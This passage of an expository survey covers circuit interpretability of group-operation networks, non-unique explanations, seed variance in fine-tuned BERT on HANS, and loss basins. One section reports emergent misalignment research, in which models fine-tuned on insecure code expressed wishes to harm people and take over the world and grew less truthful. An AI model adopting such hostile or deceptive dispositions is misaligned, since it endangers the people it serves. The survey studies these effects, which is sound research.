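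### Evidence for and against matrix multiplication

Much of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. Chughtai and colleagues found that the logits follow the characters of particular representations. In the standard representation, an answer *c* scores higher the more objects *ab* and *c* send to the same place. This number of objects equals the number of cosets, out of the 25 of the form "sends *i* to *j*", that contain both *ab* and *c*. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce logits that correlate with the character, even if it multiplies no matrices.

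Other observations favour cosets. Stander and colleagues found no matrices in the embeddings and no matrix product in the hidden layer, apart from the sign. The matrix account also doesn't explain why neurons are constant on cosets. Neurons that respond to the same coset affected the answers similarly. Their output weights had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a type of subgroup.

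Their remaining argument matters most for counting solutions. Neurons that respond to the cosets of one ten-element subgroup used one or the other of the two five-dimensional representations, depending on the run. Under the matrix account, these are two circuits, whereas Stander and colleagues consider their behaviour identical, which is true of coset detection. But the two representations differ by a factor of the sign, so circuits built on them should rank some wrong answers differently and would still count as different under a standard based on all the logits.

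Stander and colleagues also ran causal tests, changing the networks and checking whether accuracy responded as the coset account predicts. As predicted, for example, accuracy did not fall when they reversed the sign of both inputs' contributions, because sums that cancelled before still cancel. It rose when they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, as the account also predicts, because each neuron then responds to negative sums too.

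Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the identity alone, so these networks cannot use cosets in this sense.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
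| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every test result was consistent with the coset account. The tests could have refuted it, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks with a different mechanism pass too. This also weakens Stander and colleagues' argument from the absolute value against the matrix account.

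### Sets of vectors that the representation permutes

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices and the cosets describe two aspects of one structure, a finite set of vectors that every matrix of a representation ρ rearranges. They call it a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object that S5 permutes. For S4, the vectors they found are the four corners of a tetrahedron, and for A5 they are the corners of an icosahedron.

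Write *p* and *q* for vectors in the set and *v* for one further vector that all the neurons of the circuit share. The circuit computes

logit(*c*) = −Σ (*p* · ρ(*c*)*q*) · ReLU(*p* · ρ(*a*)*v* − *v* · ρ(*b*)*q*),

where the sum runs over all pairs (*p*, *q*), with one neuron for each pair. In the standard representation, the dot products of *v* with the five vectors give each object a number. If the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for objects 1 and 5 is the one in the table above.

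The formula works without a matrix product. Each answer *c* sends five objects to five places, and one neuron checks each of these moves. For the move from *i* to *j*, the neuron takes the number assigned to the object that *a* sends *i* to and subtracts the number assigned to the object that *b* sends *j* to. If *c* is right, the two objects are the same for every move, so all five neurons output zero. If *c* is wrong, the same five numbers appear on both sides of the subtractions but in a different order, so the differences add up to zero. If the five numbers are distinct, the differences are not all zero, so at least one is positive. The neuron with that positive difference fires and lowers the wrong answer's score.

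The penalty depends on which numbers the wrong answer swaps. Swapping the objects numbered 4 and 2 lowers the score by 2 points, and swapping those numbered 4 and −4 lowers it by 8. The matrix account gives both wrong answers the same score, since each is one swap away from the right one. With these five numbers, the character formula would capture only about 53% of the variance in the circuit's logits. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the variance that the formula missed in their networks to imperfect multiplication. The ρ-set circuit offers another possible explanation, that the missed variance is part of the algorithm.

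Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's response to one input comes from a ρ-set exactly when it lies within a single representation and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Chughtai and colleagues had found the first property, and Stander and colleagues had found the second. Neither property implies the other.

The size of the sets may also explain why, across seeds, networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. A full circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, and the smallest sets for the two representations differ in size.

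| Representation of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One of dimension five | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign | 10 | 100 |
| The other of dimension five | 12 | 144 |
| Dimension six | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, the order in this table matches how often the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained from 50 seeds learned each representation. The table would also explain why none of those networks learned the six-dimensional representation, which needs far more than their 128 hidden units. But some did learn the representation that needs 144, so networks must be able to work with incomplete circuits.

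### Compact proofs as a test of an explanation

Causal tests had failed to separate right explanations from wrong ones, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, the compact proof. The test is whether an explanation can be used to guarantee a network's accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input.

A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In an idealised ρ-set network, every input pair produces the same logits in a different order, so a single run gives the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one for every pair. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must also be right. A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because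 the idealised network would be too far from the real one and the guaranteed accuracy would drop towards 0%.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks they had trained on S5 from different starting weights. For 45% of them, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The coset explanation alone guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. It doesn't specify which numbers a neuron assigns to the cosets or how the last layer weights them, so the program had to assume the worst case for both.

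A useful guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but failing to get one is only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal account into a program requires choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the coset program too pessimistic. Cosets do explain part of what the networks do, and despite the 0% result, the proofs show only that the coset account is incomplete.

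### The networks that the explanation does not fit

The guarantees fell into two clusters, near 100% and at 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 depart from the ρ-set circuit, either because the vector *v* varies from neuron to neuron or because the circuit lacks some of the pairs (*p*, *q*). The guarantee averaged 91.7% over the 55 networks without either defect and was 0% for the rest, although all 100 networks were highly accurate.

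All the runs used the same architecture, settings and training pairs, so this split comes from the random start. S5 networks might learn two or more algorithms, or some runs might end in a poor version of one. The second explanation is more likely for the networks with a varying *v*, which had higher loss and larger weights than the others. Wu and colleagues suspect that they got stuck in a poor local minimum (a point where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse). The networks with missing pairs are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues speculate that these approximate the full sum by a kind of numerical integration, as Yip and colleagues found in modular addition.

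The share of networks that the explanation does not fit also depends on the group. It was 48% for S4 and 78% for A5, and the missing pairs were more common where the ρ-sets are large compared with the group. Yet every S5 network examined had the two properties found earlier, neurons within a single representation and neurons constant on cosets. Networks trained from different seeds therefore share these single-neuron properties but differ in how their neurons combine.

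### How many explanations fit one network

In S5, new evidence reduced two rival accounts to one, but that might not always happen. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of interpretability research guarantee a unique explanation, a property they call identifiability, borrowing the term from statistics. They worked with networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

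Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

Researchers often look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits in the XOR network, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then found an average of 535.8 ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with their activations, or 45,543 in total.

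Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

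As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the choice to one either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

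These totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and a network with redundant parts can contain several circuits that each perform the task. XOR also has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation can more easily fit by chance. As this would predict, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logic gates at once. The S5 networks have 14,400 inputs, which makes a chance fit much less likely. Even so, two incompatible algorithms passed the same causal test on the same weights, and this is the result that matters for comparing networks.

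### Evidence from language models

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neurons that a typical study would report, using pretrained language models from three families. Often, more than one group of neurons was each enough on its own to produce an answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure than when it was confident.

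Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analyst's choices while keeping the same model, GPT-2 small, and the same task, completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Mahale searched for circuits under 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the search method, the measure of success and the replacement for deleted activations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, and 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

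Circuit size explains part of this variation. Among circuits of equal size, only 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, but it shows how much an analyst's choices can change the circuit found in the same network. The finding that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task is therefore convincing only if the analysts used the same settings for both families and the difference is larger than a change of settings would produce within one family.

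A more basic objection is that an interchange intervention depends on an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will align any network with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also found maps that scored 100% on the John-and-Mary task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A high score can therefore come from computation in the map rather than in the network.

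Most researchers exclude the trivial matches by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that violate the linearity assumption by storing sequences in a clearly non-linear form, though it reports no known case in a pretrained language model. It also notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

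### A standard for telling two algorithms apart

Counting algorithms therefore requires a standard for when two of them are the same. The 100 S5 networks of Wu and colleagues share one algorithm if the standard is the properties of single neurons. If the standard is the complete ρ-set circuit, 55 share an algorithm and the other 45 do something else, or do the same thing badly. The 55 split further if the standard also includes which representation a circuit uses. The two sides of the dispute over clock and pizza also use different standards, since one compares neurons and the other compares logits.

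Chughtai and colleagues' case against strong universality holds under either explanation, because networks trained from different seeds use different representations under the ρ-set account and different mixtures of subgroups under the coset account. The choice of explanation does affect the number of distinct solutions and the reason why some are common.

A standard must also be able to reject a match. If it matches a network with random weights to an algorithm for a task the network cannot do, it will match every network to that algorithm. The strictest standard anyone has applied to these networks is the compact proof, under which two networks share an algorithm if one short description yields a useful guarantee for both. Compact proofs have so far worked only where a program could have checked every input anyway, and nobody has such a guarantee for how a large language model works.

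## Fine-tuned language models that match on the test set and differ beyond it

A language model's test set usually comes from the same source as its training data, so two models with equal test scores may still give different answers on other kinds of sentences. Researchers look for these differences with an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs unlike the training data.

The best-known example comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same task. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset after it has learned from a large body of text (its pretraining). The 100 models scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied widely on HANS, an out-of-distribution test.

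### The word-overlap shortcut

The task was natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, the training dataset, is a large collection of such pairs labeled with the right answers.

A model can do well on MNLI with little grasp of grammar. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this pair right by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But a model that follows this rule also wrongly answers "entailment" for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

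McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic. They counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could keep the heuristic and learn a separate rule about negation. They built HANS to detect this heuristic and two narrower versions of it.

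| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | A pair for which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

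For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that either noun could plausibly perform the action, so a model can't use common sense to guess who visited whom. A model that relies on the shortcuts should score near 100% on the pairs where they work and near 0% on the pairs where they fail. Random guessing would score about 50% on both, since HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

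Four models with quite different designs, including a fine-tuned BERT, did well on MNLI but answered "entailment" to most HANS examples. BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong.

### One hundred runs from one pretrained model

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained weights and making three passes through the same training examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers. Because both varied at once, the experiment can't separate their effects.

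On the 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526.

Accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The table lists results for these and several other types of cases where a shortcut fails, so the right answer is always "non-entailment".

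| Case type | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
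| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Phrase attached to the subject | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0% | 35% | 12% |
| Clause after "unless" or "if" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 70% | 41% |
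| Clause after a verb such as "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 2% | 42% | 17% |
| Clause joined by "or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Over all pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the runs scored between 5% and 55%. They scored between 1% and 14% where the subsequence shortcut fails, and between 3% and 24% where the constituent shortcut fails. Where the shortcuts give the right answer, every run scored at least 93% on all three, so the runs that did better on the swaps were not answering "non-entailment" to everything.

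No run learned the correct rule for subjects and objects, since even the best did only somewhat better than chance. The runs seem to differ in how heavily they rely on word overlap. On passives, however, every run answered "entailment" to nearly every pair, getting at least 99% right when that was the correct answer and at most 4% when it was not.

These results also change how to interpret the earlier test of a single BERT. That model scored 0% on the swaps and 39% on the conjunctions, but some of the later 100, which started from the same pretrained weights, reached 66% and 72%. Someone who had trained one of those instead could have concluded that BERT partly understands who did what to whom.

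### What behaviour can show about mechanisms

The HANS scores show that the runs compute different functions, so something in their computations must differ, but the scores do not identify the circuits responsible. Some runs may contain a circuit that tracks subjects and objects while others lack one. Or all 100 may have inherited such a circuit from the pretrained BERT, and fine-tuning may have changed only how much weight its output gets relative to word overlap. The second possibility is plausible because other researchers had found that BERT is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires it to tell a subject from an object. It would also fit the many intermediate scores, but so would a circuit that works on some sentences and fails on others.

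Two runs with the same HANS score may also differ inside, as the clock and pizza networks do on some accounts.

McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally good on MNLI, so that small random differences in training determine which one a run reaches. They did not test this, and HANS scores can't show whether the runs sit in separate basins, because that depends on the weights. They suggested making runs more alike by designing models with stronger built-in preferences among solutions, or by adding training examples on which the shortcuts fail.

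Similar variation had already appeared in artificial tasks. In an earlier study that the BERT study cites, 50 networks all scored above 99% on a symbol-replacement task, but their accuracy on one harder set ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The BERT study extended this evidence to a natural dataset that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule, so all models trained the same way should show the same defect. Underspecification instead produces defects that vary from run to run.

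All of the BERT runs failed on passives, which looks like a structural failure. Their scores on the swaps varied widely, as one would expect if MNLI contains too little evidence to determine how a model handles them.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained BERT-Large (340 million parameters) from five seeds and fine-tuned each model on MNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard MNLI test. Their scores on HANS and other stress tests varied much more, and models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so MNLI accuracy was almost no help in picking the best model on HANS.

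The same pattern appeared with gender stereotypes. One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% of the ordinary examples right. But when the sentence mentioned a profession, the models differed in how closely their tendency to match pronouns to professions by gender followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models.

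Image classifiers showed the same pattern. The accuracy of fifty classifiers that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. For thirty fine-tuned copies of a stronger classifier, pretrained on far more images, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, and that any claim about an architecture or training method needs to be tested with several seeds.

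### Real differences and test-set noise

Small differences in test scores between seeds may be noise. A model that gets one more borderline example right by luck is not a better model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate luck of this kind from genuine differences in accuracy. If runs make their errors on different examples independently, their test scores still vary, by an amount one can calculate from how often runs get each example wrong. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences:

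real variance ≈ *n*/(*n* − 1) · (variance of the test error − (1/*n*²) · Σ variance of the error on example *i*),

where *n* is the number of test examples. For image classifiers trained 60,000 times to convergence, the real standard deviation was 0.033 percentage points, compared with about 0.15 points in the test scores.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 BERT runs. On MNLI, two runs disagreed on about 6.9% of the examples on average. Independent errors alone would then give accuracy a standard deviation of up to about 0.19 points and spread 100 runs over as much as 0.9 points, not far from the 1.2 points observed. On the subject-object swaps, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points. So the runs may be almost equally good on MNLI, but they differ greatly in how they handle swaps.

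Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-Base (the size that McCoy, Min and Linzen used) and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on a task of recognising paraphrases.

| Model | Standard deviation of test error | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The real variance, the square of the last column, was about 100 times larger for BERT-Large. This experiment used an ordinary test set, so it doesn't show that BERT-Large learned more varied rules. Some of the variation may come from runs that went badly, because fine-tuning BERT-Large is unstable. Other researchers had suggested that a gentler learning-rate schedule and longer training would fix much of the instability.

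To study distribution shift, Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The real standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan could not explain why variance between runs grows when the test data differ from the training data. Underspecification is a natural explanation, since training constrains a model's behaviour only on data like the training data.

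### Seeds in larger language models

BERT-Large is small by current standards, and repeated fine-tuning has become more expensive as models have grown. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites this expense to explain why comparisons over several seeds are rare, and uses three seeds itself.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports fine-tuning models with five seeds on a range of standard language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy ranged from about 0.3 points on one task to 4.3 on another (variances of 0.07 and 18.22). No seed was consistently better than the others. These were ordinary tests, so the results are not direct evidence of how the models generalise beyond them.

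For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five copies of each base model on each dataset, using different random seeds, and measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about one billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on harmfulness, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

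### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a recent example of wide generalisation from narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o became hostile after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, it expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether this happens reliably. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, using two seeds for each. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on secure code. Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much worse the version trained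 on insecure code scored than the version trained on secure code, for the five models with a statistically significant gap on at least one seed.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
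| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned on both seeds, and three more did on one seed. Chance may have decided between a narrow and a broad solution in those three, but the evidence for this is weak because their gaps were positive on both seeds, and Llama's nonsignificant gap was almost as large as a significant one for Qwen3-235B. Seed 200 also gave the larger gap in all five models. This could be a coincidence, but if the seed fixed the order of the training examples, one order may have encouraged misalignment more than the other.

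Timing may also explain some of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein tested each model repeatedly during training and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In the three models that became misaligned on one seed, they still found no significant misalignment at steps 28, 32 and 36 of 40. If misalignment had started slightly later in another run, training would have ended before it showed, even if both runs would have become misaligned with more training. Two seeds aren't enough to tell whether the runs differed only in timing or learned different solutions.

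Their results on truthfulness are better evidence that seeds can lead to different solutions. In most runs where truthfulness fell, the model had learned to write insecure code first. In two runs, truthfulness fell almost from the start, as if the model had learned something general, such as being deceptive, with insecure code as one instance. With seed 200, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful when it had made only 5.9% of its progress on the coding task, but with seed 100 it fully learned the task while still truthful. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same two patterns with the seeds reversed. Schreiber and Goldstein regard these patterns as two ends of a spectrum. The evidence that seeds can produce both comes from two models.

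The choice of task can matter more than the seed. All 12 models became significantly misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched directly for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but was better aligned on general questions. They found no strong example, and the gaps between runs shrank as they added test questions, as one would expect of noise. How misaligned a model became depended mainly on how well it had learned the training data.

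This is evidence that training cannot easily reach a narrow solution, at least for this model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule rather than the seed, so they may have missed rarer outcomes. They also note that their runs could have reached different local minima that all produce broad misalignment, in which case the models would behave similarly despite having different weights.

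In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Models had seemed to recover their good behaviour quickly after a little corrective training, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. They also found that the internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it. A comparison between two fine-tuned models therefore needs matching data as well as several seeds, and similar behaviour does not guarantee similar internal changes.

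### Whether larger models vary less

Using a larger pretrained model seems to help when a skill is hard for a small model to acquire. But size does not necessarily determine which of two workable rules a model adopts, so larger models do not always vary less.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide the largest recent samples in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, training 80 models from different seeds in each setting. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. This disturbs a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

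When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. The loss on these questions, which is a continuous measure, split in the same way, so the clusters weren't caused by scoring answers as right or wrong. The loss on the training data as a whole varied smoothly across models. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all learned the format from the same mixture, but they split in the same way when it contained fewer questions. The larger models therefore needed less data to learn the format reliably, but there was still a range in which the outcome depended on the random seed.

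*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects this kind of variation to what happens inside the models. It covers ten seeds for each of several sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and reports that a model suddenly acquires a capability when it learns the attention patterns that the task needs. In these models, successful and failed runs differ at least partly in mechanism, which the HANS scores alone could not establish.

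In these cases one outcome is a failure, but Zhao and colleagues also studied a case where both outcomes are rules that fit all the training data. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which is the correct rule for English, or to follow a simpler rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary verb. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn that can sing does move", where the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" and the simpler one gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

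The training data also contained other sentences that favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of them favoured the correct rule, models with three layers clustered around 70% on the test, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models tended to follow one rule throughout, so the seed had a sharper effect. The mixture of sentences changed how often models learned each rule. Even when only 10% favoured the correct rule, models scored either 0% or 80–100%, depending on the seed. When all of the sentences favoured the correct rule, some models still learned the simpler one.

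## What decides which solution a training run reaches

If training has several attractors (solutions that it reaches from many starting points), we should be able to find them in the networks' weights and learn what sends a run to one rather than another. Researchers have looked for them by measuring the loss at points between the weights of two trained networks. For small algebraic tasks, they have also derived which solutions training should favour.

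### Basins and barriers

We can treat a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Each point has a loss, and training moves the network towards points with lower loss. A basin is a region of this space in which a path can link any two low-loss solutions without crossing a region of high loss.

This definition depends on which paths count. According to Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, curved paths of constant loss generally connect trained networks. If such paths counted, nearly all solutions would share one basin. Researchers therefore usually test the straight line between two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, and calculate the barrier along it:

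barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ *L*(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (α*L*(θ₁) + (1 − α)*L*(θ₂)) ],

where *L* is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. The formula compares the loss at each point on the line with the loss one would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode-connected (a mode is a low-loss solution).

A barrier can also appear between two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. For example, a network can compute |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), using two units with input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives the weights −1 and 1 and the same function, but halfway between the two networks both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. Because this barrier doesn't come from a difference in algorithm, researchers first reorder the units of one network to match those of the other. A layer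 of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orders, too many to try, so researchers usually pair up units with similar activations and may miss an order that would have removed the barrier.

Most of the early evidence came from image classifiers. Once researchers had matched the units between networks, separate training runs nearly always seemed to end in the same loss basin.

### Two basins among the BERT runs

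Juneja and colleagues found a different pattern in text classifiers. They used the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned, which were almost equally accurate on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. They picked the five best and five worst models on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. For each pair of models, they measured the loss on 512 MNLI examples at steps of one tenth along the straight line between the two models' weights. The loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but peaked between a good model and a bad one.

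They then compared all 100 models using the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Grouping the models by this measure gave two clusters.

| | Larger basin (88 models) | Smaller basin (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy where word overlap is misleading | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the latter | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

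The clustering used only the loss on MNLI, so the clusters did not have to match the models' HANS scores. Yet all 12 models in the smaller basin scored below about 16% on the misleading pairs. This is good evidence that the spread in HANS scores partly reflects separate regions of weight space.

Going by the figures in the table, the split into two basins accounts for only about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the misleading pairs. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicts accuracy better, since models near the edge of one basin behave somewhat like those in the other. But the larger basin contains models with very different scores, and the barriers do not explain why.

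Models in the smaller basin were less prone to at least one error, the constituent shortcut, which treats any clause of the premise as true. A model has to recognise a clause to make that mistake, so Juneja and colleagues describe the larger basin as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words.

They also tried matching units across models and found that the best match was the original order, which makes sense because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. The distance between two weight vectors separated the clusters about as well as the barriers did, so it is unclear whether the barriers matter in themselves or are only correlated with distance.

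The basins were less informative on Quora Question Pairs, where models identify duplicate questions. On a diagnostic set with scrambled word order, the two clusters differed by only 1.2 points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy (43.6 against 42.4). The gap on the ordinary test was only 0.7 points, but this was seven times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On this task, the clusters may reflect how well the models learned more than which strategy they used.

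Curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss connected models from the two basins, but along these paths the loss on the misleading HANS pairs rose well above its level at either end. Many points in weight space are therefore as good on MNLI as the trained models but rely even more on word overlap. Training tends not to end at these points, so low loss alone is not enough to make training settle at a point.

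### Where in the network the runs differ

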